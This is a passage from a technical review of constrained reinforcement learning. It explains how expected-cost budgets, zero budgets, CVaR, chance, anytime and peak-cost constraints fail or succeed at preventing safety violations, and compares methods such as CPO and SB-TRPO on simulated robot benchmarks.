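The first policy has violations in every run, while the last has none in 97.5 per cent of runs and is in violation at every step of the others. The budget allows both, although the first might suit a task where violations are minor and the last a task where any violation is a disaster. By Markov's inequality, the budget does ensure that at most a quarter of runs have 100 violations or more. To guarantee that the probability of any violation is at most 1 per cent, the budget would have to be 2,500 times smaller.

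In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) picture expected cost as the area under a curve that shows, for each amount b, the probability that the accumulated cost reaches b. For the first policy in the table, the curve is a block 1 high and 25 wide. For the last, it is a block 0.025 high and 1,000 wide. A budget on expected cost limits the area under the curve but not its shape. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, note that limits on expected values suit sampling-based algorithms well but are typically insufficient for most engineering systems.

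Even a budget of 0.01 limits the probability of a violation only when it is calculated from the start of a run. Suppose 1 per cent of runs enter a corridor where exactly one violation is certain, and the policy is safe everywhere else. The policy meets the budget, but once the agent is in the corridor, its probability of a violation is 1.

A budget of zero is the exception. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, if costs are never negative, V_C(s) = 0 if and only if the policy is persistently safe from s onwards. With d = 0, the bound d/(γᵗρ) is also zero, however rare or late the state is. A policy with a true expected cost of zero therefore has no violations at any state it visits with positive probability, even with discounting. Ganai and colleagues object that designers usually set the budget above zero, which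 is incompatible with a hard limit at each state.

The choice of cost can also make a positive limit more informative at states where the limit holds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) gives every unsafe state an immediate cost above a threshold, so that its expected cumulative cost is also above a corresponding threshold. A state with a low enough expected cumulative cost must then be safe. For example, if every unsafe state has a cost of 30 and no cost is negative, a state with V_C(s) ≤ 25 can't be unsafe. The agent may still move from there to an unsafe state with some probability, and a budget at the start does not ensure that V_C(s) ≤ 25 at every state the agent visits.

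### Errors that come from learning

The calculations so far used the true expected cost, but a learning agent has only an estimate of it. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) says that in deep reinforcement learning it is typically impossible to guarantee that the agent never runs an infeasible policy during training.

Part of the error comes from the cost critic, the network that predicts future cost. If its predictions are 5 too low on average, a policy that appears to meet a limit of 25 exactly has a true expected cost of 30. Errors at individual states can be much larger than the average error. An error of 10 at states that make up 1 per cent of the data adds only 0.1 to the average.

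*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* separates this kind of bias from sampling error. Its main safety theorem gives an upper bound on how far policies can exceed the limit during training, equal to the bias of the estimates plus terms for sampling error. Collecting more runs reduces the sampling error but not the bias, and the number of runs needed can be large. If the constraint limits the probability of a violation and training makes 1,000 updates, 95 per cent confidence that sampling error in the estimated probability stays within one percentage point throughout requires about 226,000 runs per update for that estimate alone. The number needed for the gradient also grows with the number of policy parameters. According to the paper, its experiments did not meet these conditions, but its policies were safer in practice than the theory guarantees.

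Rare violations also make estimates of the cost gradient unreliable. In the simplest estimate, each run's contribution is multiplied by its total cost, so runs without violations contribute nothing. If one run in 1,000 contains a violation, about 90 per cent of batches of 100 runs contain none. For those batches, the estimated cost gradient is zero and the update depends only on the reward. In the humanoid experiments, learning tended to stall when the cost recorded only whether a run was safe, possibly because this signal was so sparse. The experiments then used a smoother cost that rises as the robot approaches the edge of the safe set.

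Some states may never appear in the data at all. Castellano and colleagues calculate how many samples an agent needs to observe every possible transition at least once, if each has a probability of at least μ. With confidence 1 − δ, the number for each pair of state and action is

(1/μ) × log(2|S|²|A|/δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, μ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 20,000 samples per pair, or 200 million in total. The calculation also assumes a simulator that can start from any state. An agent that follows its own policy gathers data only where the policy takes it, and may learn nothing about a state until an unusual disturbance puts it there.

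The form of the policy can cause violations too. A policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution gives every range of actions some probability. Suppose any action above a threshold is unsafe and the mean is always three standard deviations below it. The chance of an unsafe action is 0.135 per cent at each step, so if the draws are independent, 49 per cent of 500-step runs contain at least one. The expected number of violations per run is only 0.7, far below a budget of 25, so the policy meets the constraint without any change. With a gap of four standard deviations, the share of runs with an unsafe action falls to 1.6 per cent.

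Cutting off the bell curve before it reaches the threshold would prevent these violations, but the designer would need to know where the threshold is. An operator can also remove the noise after training by always using the mean action, but this changes the policy, so its cost may differ from the cost measured in training.

Finally, testing can miss rare violations. At 95 per cent confidence, 100 runs without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of almost 3 per cent, and 300 with a rate of about 1 per cent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs without a violation.

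Those figures also describe the average run, so an operator may learn little from them about a particular state. A state that the policy reaches in one run out of 300 has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in the test. Even without discounting, the budget allows an expected cost of up to 300 times d at that state.

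## How often do trained policies break the constraint, even with a budget of zero?

Trained policies often break the constraint, and a budget of zero makes violations rarer but does not eliminate them. In a comparison of eleven methods that all aimed for zero cost, the safest policies on four navigation tasks still violated the constraint in 7 to 16 per cent of episodes, and all of those policies earned negative reward.

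### What the benchmarks measure

Most of the evidence comes from two suites of simulated robot tasks. OpenAI released one of them, Safety Gym, in November 2019. Its 18 main tasks combine three robots (a simple point-like robot, a car and the four-legged Doggo) with three jobs: reaching a target, pressing a button and pushing a box. Every episode, or run, has a new random layout, so an agent can't memorise one safe path. Ray and colleagues also trained agents without constraints, to check that doing the job well did not automatically make the robot safe.

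*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added more robots, including an ant and a racing car, and more tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for driving round a circle but must not cross certain boundaries. In the velocity tasks, simulated runners have a speed limit. In other tasks, robots incur costs for entering marked hazard zones, hitting pillars or objects that move, and touching fragile vases.

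The usual budget is 25 per episode. If an episode has 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1, this budget allows the robot to be unsafe 2.5 per cent of the time. A method "satisfies the constraint" in these benchmarks if its average total cost per episode, measured over many episodes, is at most 25, even if every episode includes an unsafe step.

### Results with a budget of 25

Constraints greatly reduce cost. On the velocity tasks, Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian had 98 per cent lower cost than unconstrained PPO, and 45 per cent lower reward.

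Staying within the limit is harder on navigation tasks. Ji and colleagues report results for eight constrained methods on 20 navigation tasks at the easier level, and the average cost was above the limit of 25 in 87 of the 160 combinations. Some of the overshoots are small enough to be chance, since each average comes from only ten rounds of evaluation. Others are too large for that, such as CUP's average cost of 137 on a task where a car has to press buttons. On the velocity tasks, the table from Ji and colleagues shows four averages above the limit, including 60 for TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid, although they write that every constrained method stayed within it.

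In their 2026 experiments on CSPO, Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve methods, again with a budget of 25, and trained each method five times on each task. The table shows the average cost of five of the methods on the four navigation tasks.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | C-TRPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 23.4 | 25.8 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 34.7 |
| CarGoal | 24.0 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
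| PointButton | 24.4 | 24.1 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 28.6 |
| PointGoal | 23.7 | 22.0 | 26.9 | 24.8 | 27.5 |

FOCOPS averaged 30.8 on PointGoal. CSPO was within the budget on all nine tasks and earned the most reward of any compliant method on the navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah, however, FOCOPS earned more reward than CSPO (2,871 versus 2,008), at a cost of 20.3.

Most of the violations are small, and a designer could fix many of them by setting the limit a little lower. But whether a method stays within the limit also seems to depend on its implementation and settings. PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 22.0 on PointGoal here and 37.6 on a PointGoal task in Ji and colleagues' tests.

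The type of average also affects how safe a policy appears. Belouadah and colleagues report the interquartile mean over the last 100 epochs of training, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This is sensible for comparing rewards, because one lucky run can't distort the figure, but for costs it discards the high values that an operator would worry about. If a quarter of the results had a cost of 100 and the rest had a cost of 20, the interquartile mean would be 20 and the ordinary mean would be 40.

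### What a budget of zero means

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive budget is the wrong target when any cost represents a catastrophe, such as a robot striking a person. They also object that a positive budget mixes the safety requirement with a setting that someone has to tune. To make progress, agents needed to incur a cost of about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks and well below 1 on the velocity tasks, so no single budget suits them all.

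A budget of zero, by contrast, rules out violations with probability 1 if costs are never negative, because any chance of a positive cost at any step would raise the expected total above zero. Conversely, a policy that never incurs a cost meets this budget. Existing CMDP algorithms can therefore be applied to a hard constraint without changes, but they have difficulty meeting it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, observed that with a budget close to zero, an agent often either stops improving or keeps incurring costs. They explain that an episode can have thousands of steps and a single bad one breaks the limit, while the episode's total cost gives little indication of which action was at fault. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, tested CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero on a version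 of PointGoal where any collision ends the episode. Over ten training runs, both methods learned policies that rushed for short-term reward, earning high returns but still colliding fairly often.

### Why the multiplier gets stuck

With a budget of zero, a policy's expected cost can never be below the budget, so a multiplier method never lowers its multiplier. Each update adds η × J_C(π), which is either zero or positive.

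In Wagner and colleagues' experiments, the multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian starts at 0.001 and has a learning rate of 0.035. Its optimiser, Adam, rescales each step, so under a steady stream of violations the multiplier would rise by about 0.035 per epoch whether the average cost was 2 or 200. After 1,000 epochs it would be about 35. The policy may violate the constraint often early in training and then become overly cautious, and the multiplier's starting value strongly affects the outcome. PID control is a partial exception because its proportional and derivative terms can shrink when cost falls, although its running total of past excesses can't.

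There may also be no correct Lagrange multiplier, because no policy is strictly feasible when the budget is zero. CSPO's analysis also assumes a strictly feasible policy. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the lack of one does little harm in theory, because the linear program still has a finite multiplier. For instance, the delivery vehicle stays off route B at any multiplier above 0.1.

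With continuous actions, the price may have to be infinite. Suppose a robot can exceed its speed limit by any amount v between 0 and 1, with reward v and cost v². The only policy with zero cost has v = 0. For a price λ of at least 0.5, the robot maximises

v − λv²,

and the best choice is v = 1/(2λ). At λ = 10 it exceeds the limit by 0.05, and at λ = 100 by 0.005. Every finite price leaves some violation, because the first bit of speeding costs almost nothing.

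### How CPO can lose the reward for good

CPO doesn't accumulate a multiplier that could get stuck, but with a budget of zero it may never stop taking recovery steps, which reduce cost without regard to reward.

Wagner and colleagues show the consequences in a problem with two decisions. At the first state, the agent either goes on to a second state or turns away and earns no reward. At the second state, one action is safe and the other incurs a cost. The best policy always goes on and then takes the safe action, so it earns the full reward at zero cost.

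Let q be the probability of going on to the second state and p the probability of taking the unsafe action there. If we ignore discounting, the expected cost is proportional to q × p. An agent can lower it by acting more safely at the second state or by going there less often. CPO does both, because that reduces the expected cost fastest within the trust region.

The KL divergence is infinite if a new policy gives zero probability to an action that the old policy sometimes took, so p can keep shrinking but never reach zero. Every policy in the trust region therefore has a cost above zero, and CPO stays in recovery permanently. It never raises q again, because that would only add to the cost.

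The size of the loss is easy to work out for very small updates and γ close to 1. The steepest reduction in cost then follows the path

dq/dp = q(1 − q)/(1 − p).

Along this path, the odds of going on, q/(1 − q), are proportional to 1/(1 − p). At the start, q = p = 0.5, so the odds are 1 and 1/(1 − p) is 2. As p falls to zero, 1/(1 − p) falls to 1, so the odds halve to 0.5 and q falls to one third. CPO drives the cost towards zero but finishes with a third of the available reward, down from half at the start.

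### Asking for only part of the reduction

Wagner and colleagues' method, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), has no recovery phase. At each update, it calculates the largest cost reduction that the trust region allows and requires only a fraction β of that reduction. It uses any remaining freedom to increase reward. In the two-decision problem, the agent can meet this weaker requirement by acting more safely at the second state, without also avoiding that state. With β = 1, the update is essentially the same as CPO's.

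The practical version computes two steps, one that is best for reward and one that is best for reducing cost, and mixes them. Suppose the reward step would raise the predicted cost by 1 and the safety step would lower it by 2. With β = 0.75, the mixture has to lower it by 1.5. If μ is the weight on the safety step, then

(1 − μ) × 1 + μ × (−2) = −1.5,

so μ = 0.83. If the reward step already lowered the cost by 1.5 or more, the safety step would get no weight at all.

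For finite problems and exact updates, Wagner and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the lowest achievable value, and that for any β below 1 the reward converges to the best possible at that cost. For the practical version, they prove only that a small enough step lowers the cost if the cost gradient isn't zero, and doesn't lower the reward if the safety step doesn't conflict with the reward gradient. Both of these weaker claims assume exact gradients.

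### Ten existing methods with a budget of zero

Wagner and colleagues compare SB-TRPO with ten existing methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using the harder level for the navigation tasks. Each method had five training runs of 20 million steps. The existing methods had a budget of zero, and SB-TRPO used β = 0.75 throughout. The paper reports average reward, average cost and the safety probability, which is the fraction of episodes with no violations. The safety probability is much closer than average cost to what a hard constraint requires.

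The results for Point Goal, where a simple robot has to reach targets among hazards and vases, were as follows.

| Method | Safety probability | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 0.88 | 8.7 | −2.5 |
| CPO | 0.86 | 9.3 | −1.5 |
| RCPO | 0.85 | 12 | 0.0 |
| PID Lagrangian | 0.81 | 17 | −2.3 |
| PCPO | 0.81 | 18 | −1.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.79 | 17 | 0.1 |
| SB-TRPO | 0.68 | 18 | 2.4 |
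| P3O | 0.64 | 36 | 0.05 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.47 | 42 | 2.8 |
| FOCOPS | 0.34 | 88 | 6.5 |
| CUP | 0.15 | 110 | 7.2 |

Seven of the eleven methods have an average cost below 25 and would pass the customary test, even though 12 to 32 per cent of their episodes contain a violation. Those episodes also tend to have high costs. CPO's average cost is 9.3, but only 14 per cent of its episodes have any cost, so the average cost of an unsafe episode is about 66. For SB-TRPO, that average is about 56.

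The six safest methods made almost no progress on the task. A negative reward here means that the robot tended to move away from its target. In videos of a similar task with a car, CPO and C-TRPO stayed out of the area with the obstacles. Part of the methods' safety therefore comes from the robot not attempting the task, and that part would probably be lost if the robot were forced to attempt it.

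SB-TRPO is the only method in the table with both a safety probability above one half and a clearly positive reward. That reward is small, though, compared with unconstrained PPO, which had a reward of 26.4 and a cost of 159 on the same task in separate tests by Ji and colleagues.

Results were better on the easier tasks. SB-TRPO had a safety probability of 0.99 on Car Circle, 0.98 on Swimmer and 1.0 on Hopper, with good rewards. Its advantage over other methods was smaller on these tasks, and on Hopper, CPO and FOCOPS matched its safety probability and earned slightly more reward.

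On the four Push and Goal tasks, the highest safety probability was 0.93, which CPO reached on Car Push, again with negative reward. SB-TRPO's safety probability ranged from 0.66 to 0.79.

Wagner and colleagues also measured the angle between each policy update and the reward gradient. On Car Circle, most CPO and C-TRPO updates were at right angles to the gradient or pointed away from it, which suggests that both methods spent much of their training in recovery. Most SB-TRPO updates were at 60 to 70 degrees to the gradient, so they usually improved reward as well. These results support the explanation from the two-decision problem.

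The comparison favours SB-TRPO in tuning. Wagner and colleagues chose its β after trying values from 0.6 to 0.9, while the existing methods ran with their library's default settings, whose usual budget is 25. More tuning might have helped the multiplier methods in particular.

In the experiments, a higher β increased safety and reduced reward, and the trade-off was nearly linear. The theory doesn't predict this, since every β between 0 and 1 should eventually lead to zero cost. SB-TRPO removes the budget as a tuning parameter, but β partly replaces it.

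### Why violations remain

Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to problems that all the methods share, especially noisy estimates and sparse costs. In Goal and Push, the agent receives a cost only when it touches something it should avoid, so a robot that misses a hazard by a centimetre gets the same signal as one that stays a metre away.

The signal also becomes weaker as the policy improves, because a batch without violations gives no cost gradient. Each update uses 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If 1 per cent of episodes contain a violation, SB-TRPO optimises only for reward in about 82 per cent of its updates (0.99²⁰ = 0.82), which may lead the robot back towards the hazards. On Car Circle, policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes started violating the constraint again before recovering.

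### Relaxing the budget to 15

Four of the existing methods were also tested with a budget of 15. The table gives the results for CPO and C-TRPO. Each entry shows the safety probability, then the "safe reward", which is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

| Task | CPO, budget 0 | CPO, budget 15 | C-TRPO, budget 0 | C-TRPO, budget 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.99; 0.96 | 0.54; 8.3 | 0.97; 0.54 | 0.69; 11 |
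| Point Push | 0.77; −1.2 | 0.61; 0.24 | 0.83; −1.4 | 0.58; 0.48 |
| Point Goal | 0.86; −1.3 | 0.69; 0.29 | 0.88; −2.2 | 0.66; 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 0.99; −3.8 | 0.001; 0.001 | 0.97; −18 | 0.009; 0.05 |

Average cost can be a poor guide to individual episodes. In Swimmer, with a budget of 15, nearly every episode included some speeding. The policies had spread the permitted cost across all their episodes, which the constraint allows.

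Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks, the larger budget made the methods much less safe without substantially improving reward. This is hard to reconcile with the results on Car Circle, where CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11. Safe reward can't show whether the conclusion holds on Swimmer, because it is close to zero whenever almost every episode has a violation, however well the robot swims.

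On Point Goal, the larger budget brought C-TRPO close to SB-TRPO, which had a safety probability of 0.68 and a safe reward of 1.6. A positive budget can evidently help an algorithm learn even when the real requirement is zero cost, but the right size varies by task and nobody knows it in advance.

### Training, severity and the real world

All of these figures describe policies at or near the end of training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final policy, which leaves out the harm done while learning. Ray and colleagues had recommended a third measure, the average cost over the whole of training. Wagner and colleagues don't address harm during training because they assume it takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting. Belouadah and colleagues' recovery measures cover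 training, but they depend on each epoch's average cost, so an epoch that counts as safe can contain many violations.

The safety probability doesn't reflect how severe violations are, so an episode with one grazed vase counts the same as one spent entirely inside a hazard. It also depends on episode length. If a robot completes 68 per cent of its 1,000-step episodes safely and the risk is the same throughout, it would complete only 46 per cent of 2,000-step episodes safely. Because the layouts are random, the figure is an average over easy and difficult ones.

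Finally, violations in a simulator injure no one, and simulated hazards are simpler than real ones. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not transfer well to complex safety-critical applications, and that their tasks lack constraints specific to robots working with people. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining SB-TRPO with separate safeguards once a policy is in use.

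## Can a stricter limit on whole trajectories close the gap?

Stricter limits on whole trajectories close only part of the gap. Most make high-cost trajectories rarer, and a few rule them out, but a trajectory can usually stay within its limit and still contain a violation. The requirements that come closest to protecting individual states are hard to compute or need a known model, and every stricter limit can reduce reward.

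### Limits on the worst runs

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level ε is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of runs. Under the delivery vehicle's best policy, a quarter of trips cost 10 and the rest cost nothing. The worst 10 per cent of trips all take route B and cost 10, so the 10 per cent CVaR is 10, although the average cost is 2.5.

Algorithms usually calculate CVaR with the formula

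CVaR_ε = min over η of ( η + E[max(0, C − η)] / ε ),

where C is the total cost of a run. For the vehicle, η = 0 gives 25 and η = 10 gives 10, which is the minimum. An agent can estimate the expectation from samples and adjust η along with the policy.

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues proposed a CVaR limit for reinforcement learning in 2017. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 2017 method uses a Lagrange multiplier and adds a variable to the state to help calculate the CVaR. The method does not guarantee safety during training.

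When violations are rare, a CVaR limit is equivalent to a smaller budget for expected cost. If fewer than a fraction ε of runs have any cost, the worst fraction ε includes all of them, and the CVaR equals the expected cost divided by ε. A limit of 2.5 on the 10 per cent CVaR is then the same as a budget of 0.25, which still allows a cost of 1,000 in one run out of 4,000.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that a run costs more than ℓ. An agent could estimate this probability by counting the runs over the limit, but if there are few of them, the estimate is very noisy. Their method, Canary, uses the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost over all runs instead. By Cantelli's inequality, any distribution with μ below ℓ satisfies

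Pr(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²),

and Canary requires the right side to be at most ε. The inequality has to cover the worst possible distribution, so it is cautious. For the vehicle, with ℓ = 2.5 and ε = 10 per cent, the requirements compare as follows.

| Requirement on the cost of a trip | Largest share of trips on B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average at most 2.5 | 25% | 1.25 |
| Above 2.5 on at most 10% of trips | 10% | 1.10 |
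| 10% CVaR at most 2.5 | 2.5% | 1.025 |
| Cantelli bound at most 10% | 0.66% | 1.007 |

The order of the last three rows holds in general, because every policy that meets the Cantelli limit also meets the CVaR limit, and every policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the limit on the probability.

To estimate the variance, Canary needs the expected square of the total cost. If a run has accumulated a cost of y, a further cost of c raises the square by 2yc + c². When the state includes y, the squared total is a sum of per-step costs, so Canary can use the same kind of update as CPO. It also has a similar worst-case bound on how far a new policy can exceed the limit. The bound again contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)² and does not account for estimation errors.

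Using all the runs helps more when costs are more common. For N runs, the relative variance of the estimated constraint is proportional to 1/(εN) for CVaR and 1/(fN) for Canary, where f is the share of runs with any cost. Canary's variance is lower by a factor of 50 if every run has some cost and ε is 2 per cent, but this advantage disappears if only disasters have a cost.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with ε at 2 per cent on a four-legged robot with a limited battery, a robot that must reach targets among hazards, and a small frozen lake. They compared it with CPO applied to the 0-or-1 cost of exceeding the limit and with a version of CPO that limits CVaR. Each entry in the table gives the share of runs over the limit, then the reward.

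| Task | Canary | CPO with CVaR | CPO with 0-or-1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.2%; 81 | 3.8%; 123 | 3.0%; 203 |
| Targets | 1.1%; 4.0 | 1.5%; 6.4 | 6.0%; 12.1 |
| Frozen lake | 1.6%; 0.67 | 2.0%; 0.93 | 4.1%; 0.96 |

Canary met the 2 per cent limit in 82 of 90 training runs, but it earned the least reward of the three methods on every task. On the two robot tasks, all of its policies still violated the Cantelli limit at the end of training. Most of them met the 2 per cent limit anyway, because the Cantelli inequality overstates the risk. On the target task, the limit on total cost was 100, so a trajectory with a total cost of 99 counted as safe.

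### Limits on the chance of any violation

A chance constraint on the whole trajectory limits the probability that anything goes wrong at all. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

Pr(s_t is safe at every step t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

Each run gives only a yes or no, so estimates of this constraint's gradient are noisy. Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to δ is easier but, as explained earlier, can be far too strict.

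Chen and Paternain look for a compromise by counting the windows of N + 1 consecutive steps that contain a violation. With N = 0 each step is its own window, and with N = T the only window is the whole run. They prove that, for any N, a policy meets the chance constraint if the expected number of such windows is at most δ.

An intermediate value of N can be stricter than either extreme. An isolated violation in the middle of a run makes one window unsafe if N = 0, ten if N = 9 and one if N = T. The algorithm avoids this problem by using the windows only to reward the policy for safe behaviour, and adjusting the multiplier according to the share of runs that were safe throughout. In simulations with a ball and a car, it achieved a better trade-off between return and safety than methods at the two extremes.

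A chance constraint has no effect on what a policy does after the first violation, since the run has already failed. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a constraint can even make deliberate failure worthwhile. In its example, a delivery robot has to reach its target safely with probability 0.6 and use as little energy as possible. The standard solution gives up on some runs, which saves energy, and takes a long, safe route on the others.

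A smaller example shows why. Suppose a robot can either do nothing, which uses no energy and always fails, or attempt a task, which uses one unit of energy and succeeds half the time. If it has to succeed in at least 25 per cent of runs, the policy that uses the least energy is to attempt the task in only half of them.

Schmid and colleagues instead minimise only the energy used on safe runs. Always trying is then also an optimal policy, and it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. For the delivery robot, the change reduced the average energy of successful runs from 21.8 to 19.7. Their exact solution uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the run and requires the dynamics to be known. The required probability of success is still 0.6, so up to 40 per cent of runs may fail.

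### Budgets that hold on every run

When every run must stay within a budget, low-cost runs can't offset high-cost ones. The agent must keep track of past costs to meet this limit, so Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d and, without discounting, falls by the amount of each cost. If z falls below zero, the agent receives a large penalty n instead of its usual reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy without a separate constraint.

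If the penalty is infinite, any policy with a finite expected result must stay within the budget with probability 1. But an algorithm can only use a finite penalty, and no finite value works for every problem. Suppose route B earns the vehicle an extra reward of 1 and breaks the budget once in a million trips. The penalty then has to exceed a million to keep the vehicle off B. In tests on a double pendulum, raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over the budget, but some runs went over again at 10,000 and 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

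On the simpler tasks, their policies stayed within the budget in every test trajectory, and the paper calls them safe with probability 1. The tests covered five training runs, with 100 trajectories for each resulting policy, and 500 safe trajectories cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.6 per cent. In Safety Gym, a few trajectories exceeded the budget. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO exceeded it regularly, and a CVaR limit also left a significant number of high-cost trajectories.

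Making the budget part of the state can also let a policy work at different budgets without retraining. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with random budgets between 5 and 100, and the same policies worked at budgets of 40 and 80. The method does not prevent violations during training.

In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues also track the accumulated cost and penalise only the runs that exceed the limit. A large enough finite penalty guarantees that the average cost stays within the limit, and an infinite penalty guarantees this for every run. The stricter limit can reduce the reward. In their example, two paths earn 8 at a cost of 5, a third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the limit is 4. A limit on every run allows only the third path, which earns 3, while a limit on the average would let the agent take a higher-cost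 path half the time and the third path otherwise, for an average reward of 5.5.

### Budgets that hold at every moment

A total can be within its budget at the end of a run and still have exceeded it on the way. If a car with a 50-litre tank burns 60 litres and then takes on 30, its net consumption is only 30 litres, but it would have run out of fuel before it reached the pump. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require the accumulated cost to stay within the budget B at every step, with probability 1:

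Pr(c_1 + … + c_k ≤ B for every k) = 1.

If costs are never negative, this is the same as a budget on every run. McMahan and Zhu prove that policies without a memory of past costs can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. For example, suppose the vehicle makes two trips with a joint budget of 10, and route B now costs 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. Without memory, the vehicle can take B on only one of the trips, for a total reward of 3. With memory, it can take B first, and again if the first trip was free, for an expected reward of 3.5.

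The only part of its history the agent needs to remember is the cost it has accumulated so far. McMahan and Zhu's algorithm lists every pair of state and accumulated cost that the agent can reach without risking an immediate violation. It then solves the resulting problem with ordinary methods, which also eliminate dead ends where no safe action remains. The best policy never has to randomise, whereas under a limit on expected cost it may have to.

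However, the list can become very long, because the number of possible totals may double with every step. The problem is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This is because it includes the knapsack problem, where the agent can take or leave an item at each step, each item has a value and a weight, and the total weight must not exceed B. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard.

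Rounding the costs makes the problem manageable if the largest possible cost is not too big. With a single budget, the algorithm can then efficiently find a policy that earns at least the optimal reward and exceeds the budget by at most ε. Running it with the budget reduced by ε guarantees that the cost never exceeds the original budget, but the reward may be much lower. For example, a vehicle with a budget of 10 per trip can always take the original route B and earn 2. With a budget of 9.99, it must take A and earn 1. In McMahan and Zhu's tests on random knapsack problems, the two versions earned similar rewards.

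Their method can also learn from samples when the model is unknown, but they leave open how to learn such a policy without exceeding the budget during training.

### Limits on the peak cost

A budget of 20 per run still allows 20 unsafe steps each time. A peak-cost constraint instead limits the largest single cost, requiring c(s) ≤ b in every state that the policy reaches with positive probability, however small.

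The constraint is hard to check because the agent would have to know every state it could reach. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces it with a limit on a kind of expected peak cost, which a critic can learn. The two limits are equivalent if nothing is random, but an example in the paper's appendix shows that they can differ greatly when the policy is random.

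An agent can stop, with reward 4 and cost 0, or continue, with reward 8 and cost 0.5, after which it faces the same choice again. The limit b is 0.4, so the original constraint forbids continuing. If the agent stops with probability p, the expected peak is (1 − p)/2, which meets the limit when p is at least 0.2. The best policy under the replacement therefore continues 80 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of runs exceed the limit at the first step. This can happen because the replacement, though designed to avoid limiting an average, still limits the average peak across runs.

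Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use this example to show that multiplier methods can fail here. With γ = 0.9, the best policy of this form earns about 25.7, while the dual problem gives 64.8, so the duality gap is not zero. (The printed proof has a sign error and finds a multiplier of −152. The correct multiplier is 152, and the gap is the same.)

The paper's own method has no multiplier. It divides the negative of the return by a large constant β, compares the result with the size of the violation, and reduces whichever is larger. The method is robust, meaning that the limit has to hold for the worst transition probabilities in a given range. If β is at least 1/((1 − γ)ε), the solution exceeds the limit by at most ε. This guarantee bounds the expected peak and assumes an exact solution, but the paper does not prove that the neural-network version converges to one.

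In one test, a cart had to balance a pole and stay within 1 unit of the centre while gravity varied at random. The robust policy had a peak cost of zero, whereas a policy trained with multipliers exceeded the limit. But the limit was loose, because the cost outside the safe zone was the cart's distance from the centre and the limit was 2. A policy could therefore meet the limit with the cart almost 1 unit outside the zone.

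### Limits after every history

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, address the problem that an ordinary budget applies only at the start. They require

V_C(h) ≤ θ(s) for every history h that the policy can produce,

where V_C(h) is the expected discounted cost from that point on, s is the current state and θ(s) is its limit. A policy can no longer use cheap runs to offset a state where the expected cost is high.

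This requirement also closes most of the loophole that discounting creates. With a limit of 0.01 in every state, a policy that takes a 30 per cent risk of a violation only at the last step is infeasible, because its expected cost just before that step is 0.3. Small risks can still add up. With γ = 0.99, a constant risk of one in 10,000 per step meets the same limit, but about 5 per cent of 500-step runs would contain a violation.

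The result can depend on how the designer defines the states. Suppose the limit on expected future cost is 2.5 at every state. If "on route B" is a state with an expected future cost of 10, the limit forbids the vehicle from ever entering it. If the designer instead assigns that cost to the choice at the junction, the junction is the only relevant state, and the limit still allows the vehicle to take B on a quarter of trips.

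Policies under this requirement may need memory. In Gan and Mandal's example, the agent starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and then moves to s₃. At s₃ it can choose action a, which has no reward or cost, or action b, which has a reward and a cost of 1. The limits are 0 at s₁ and 1 at s₂ and s₃.

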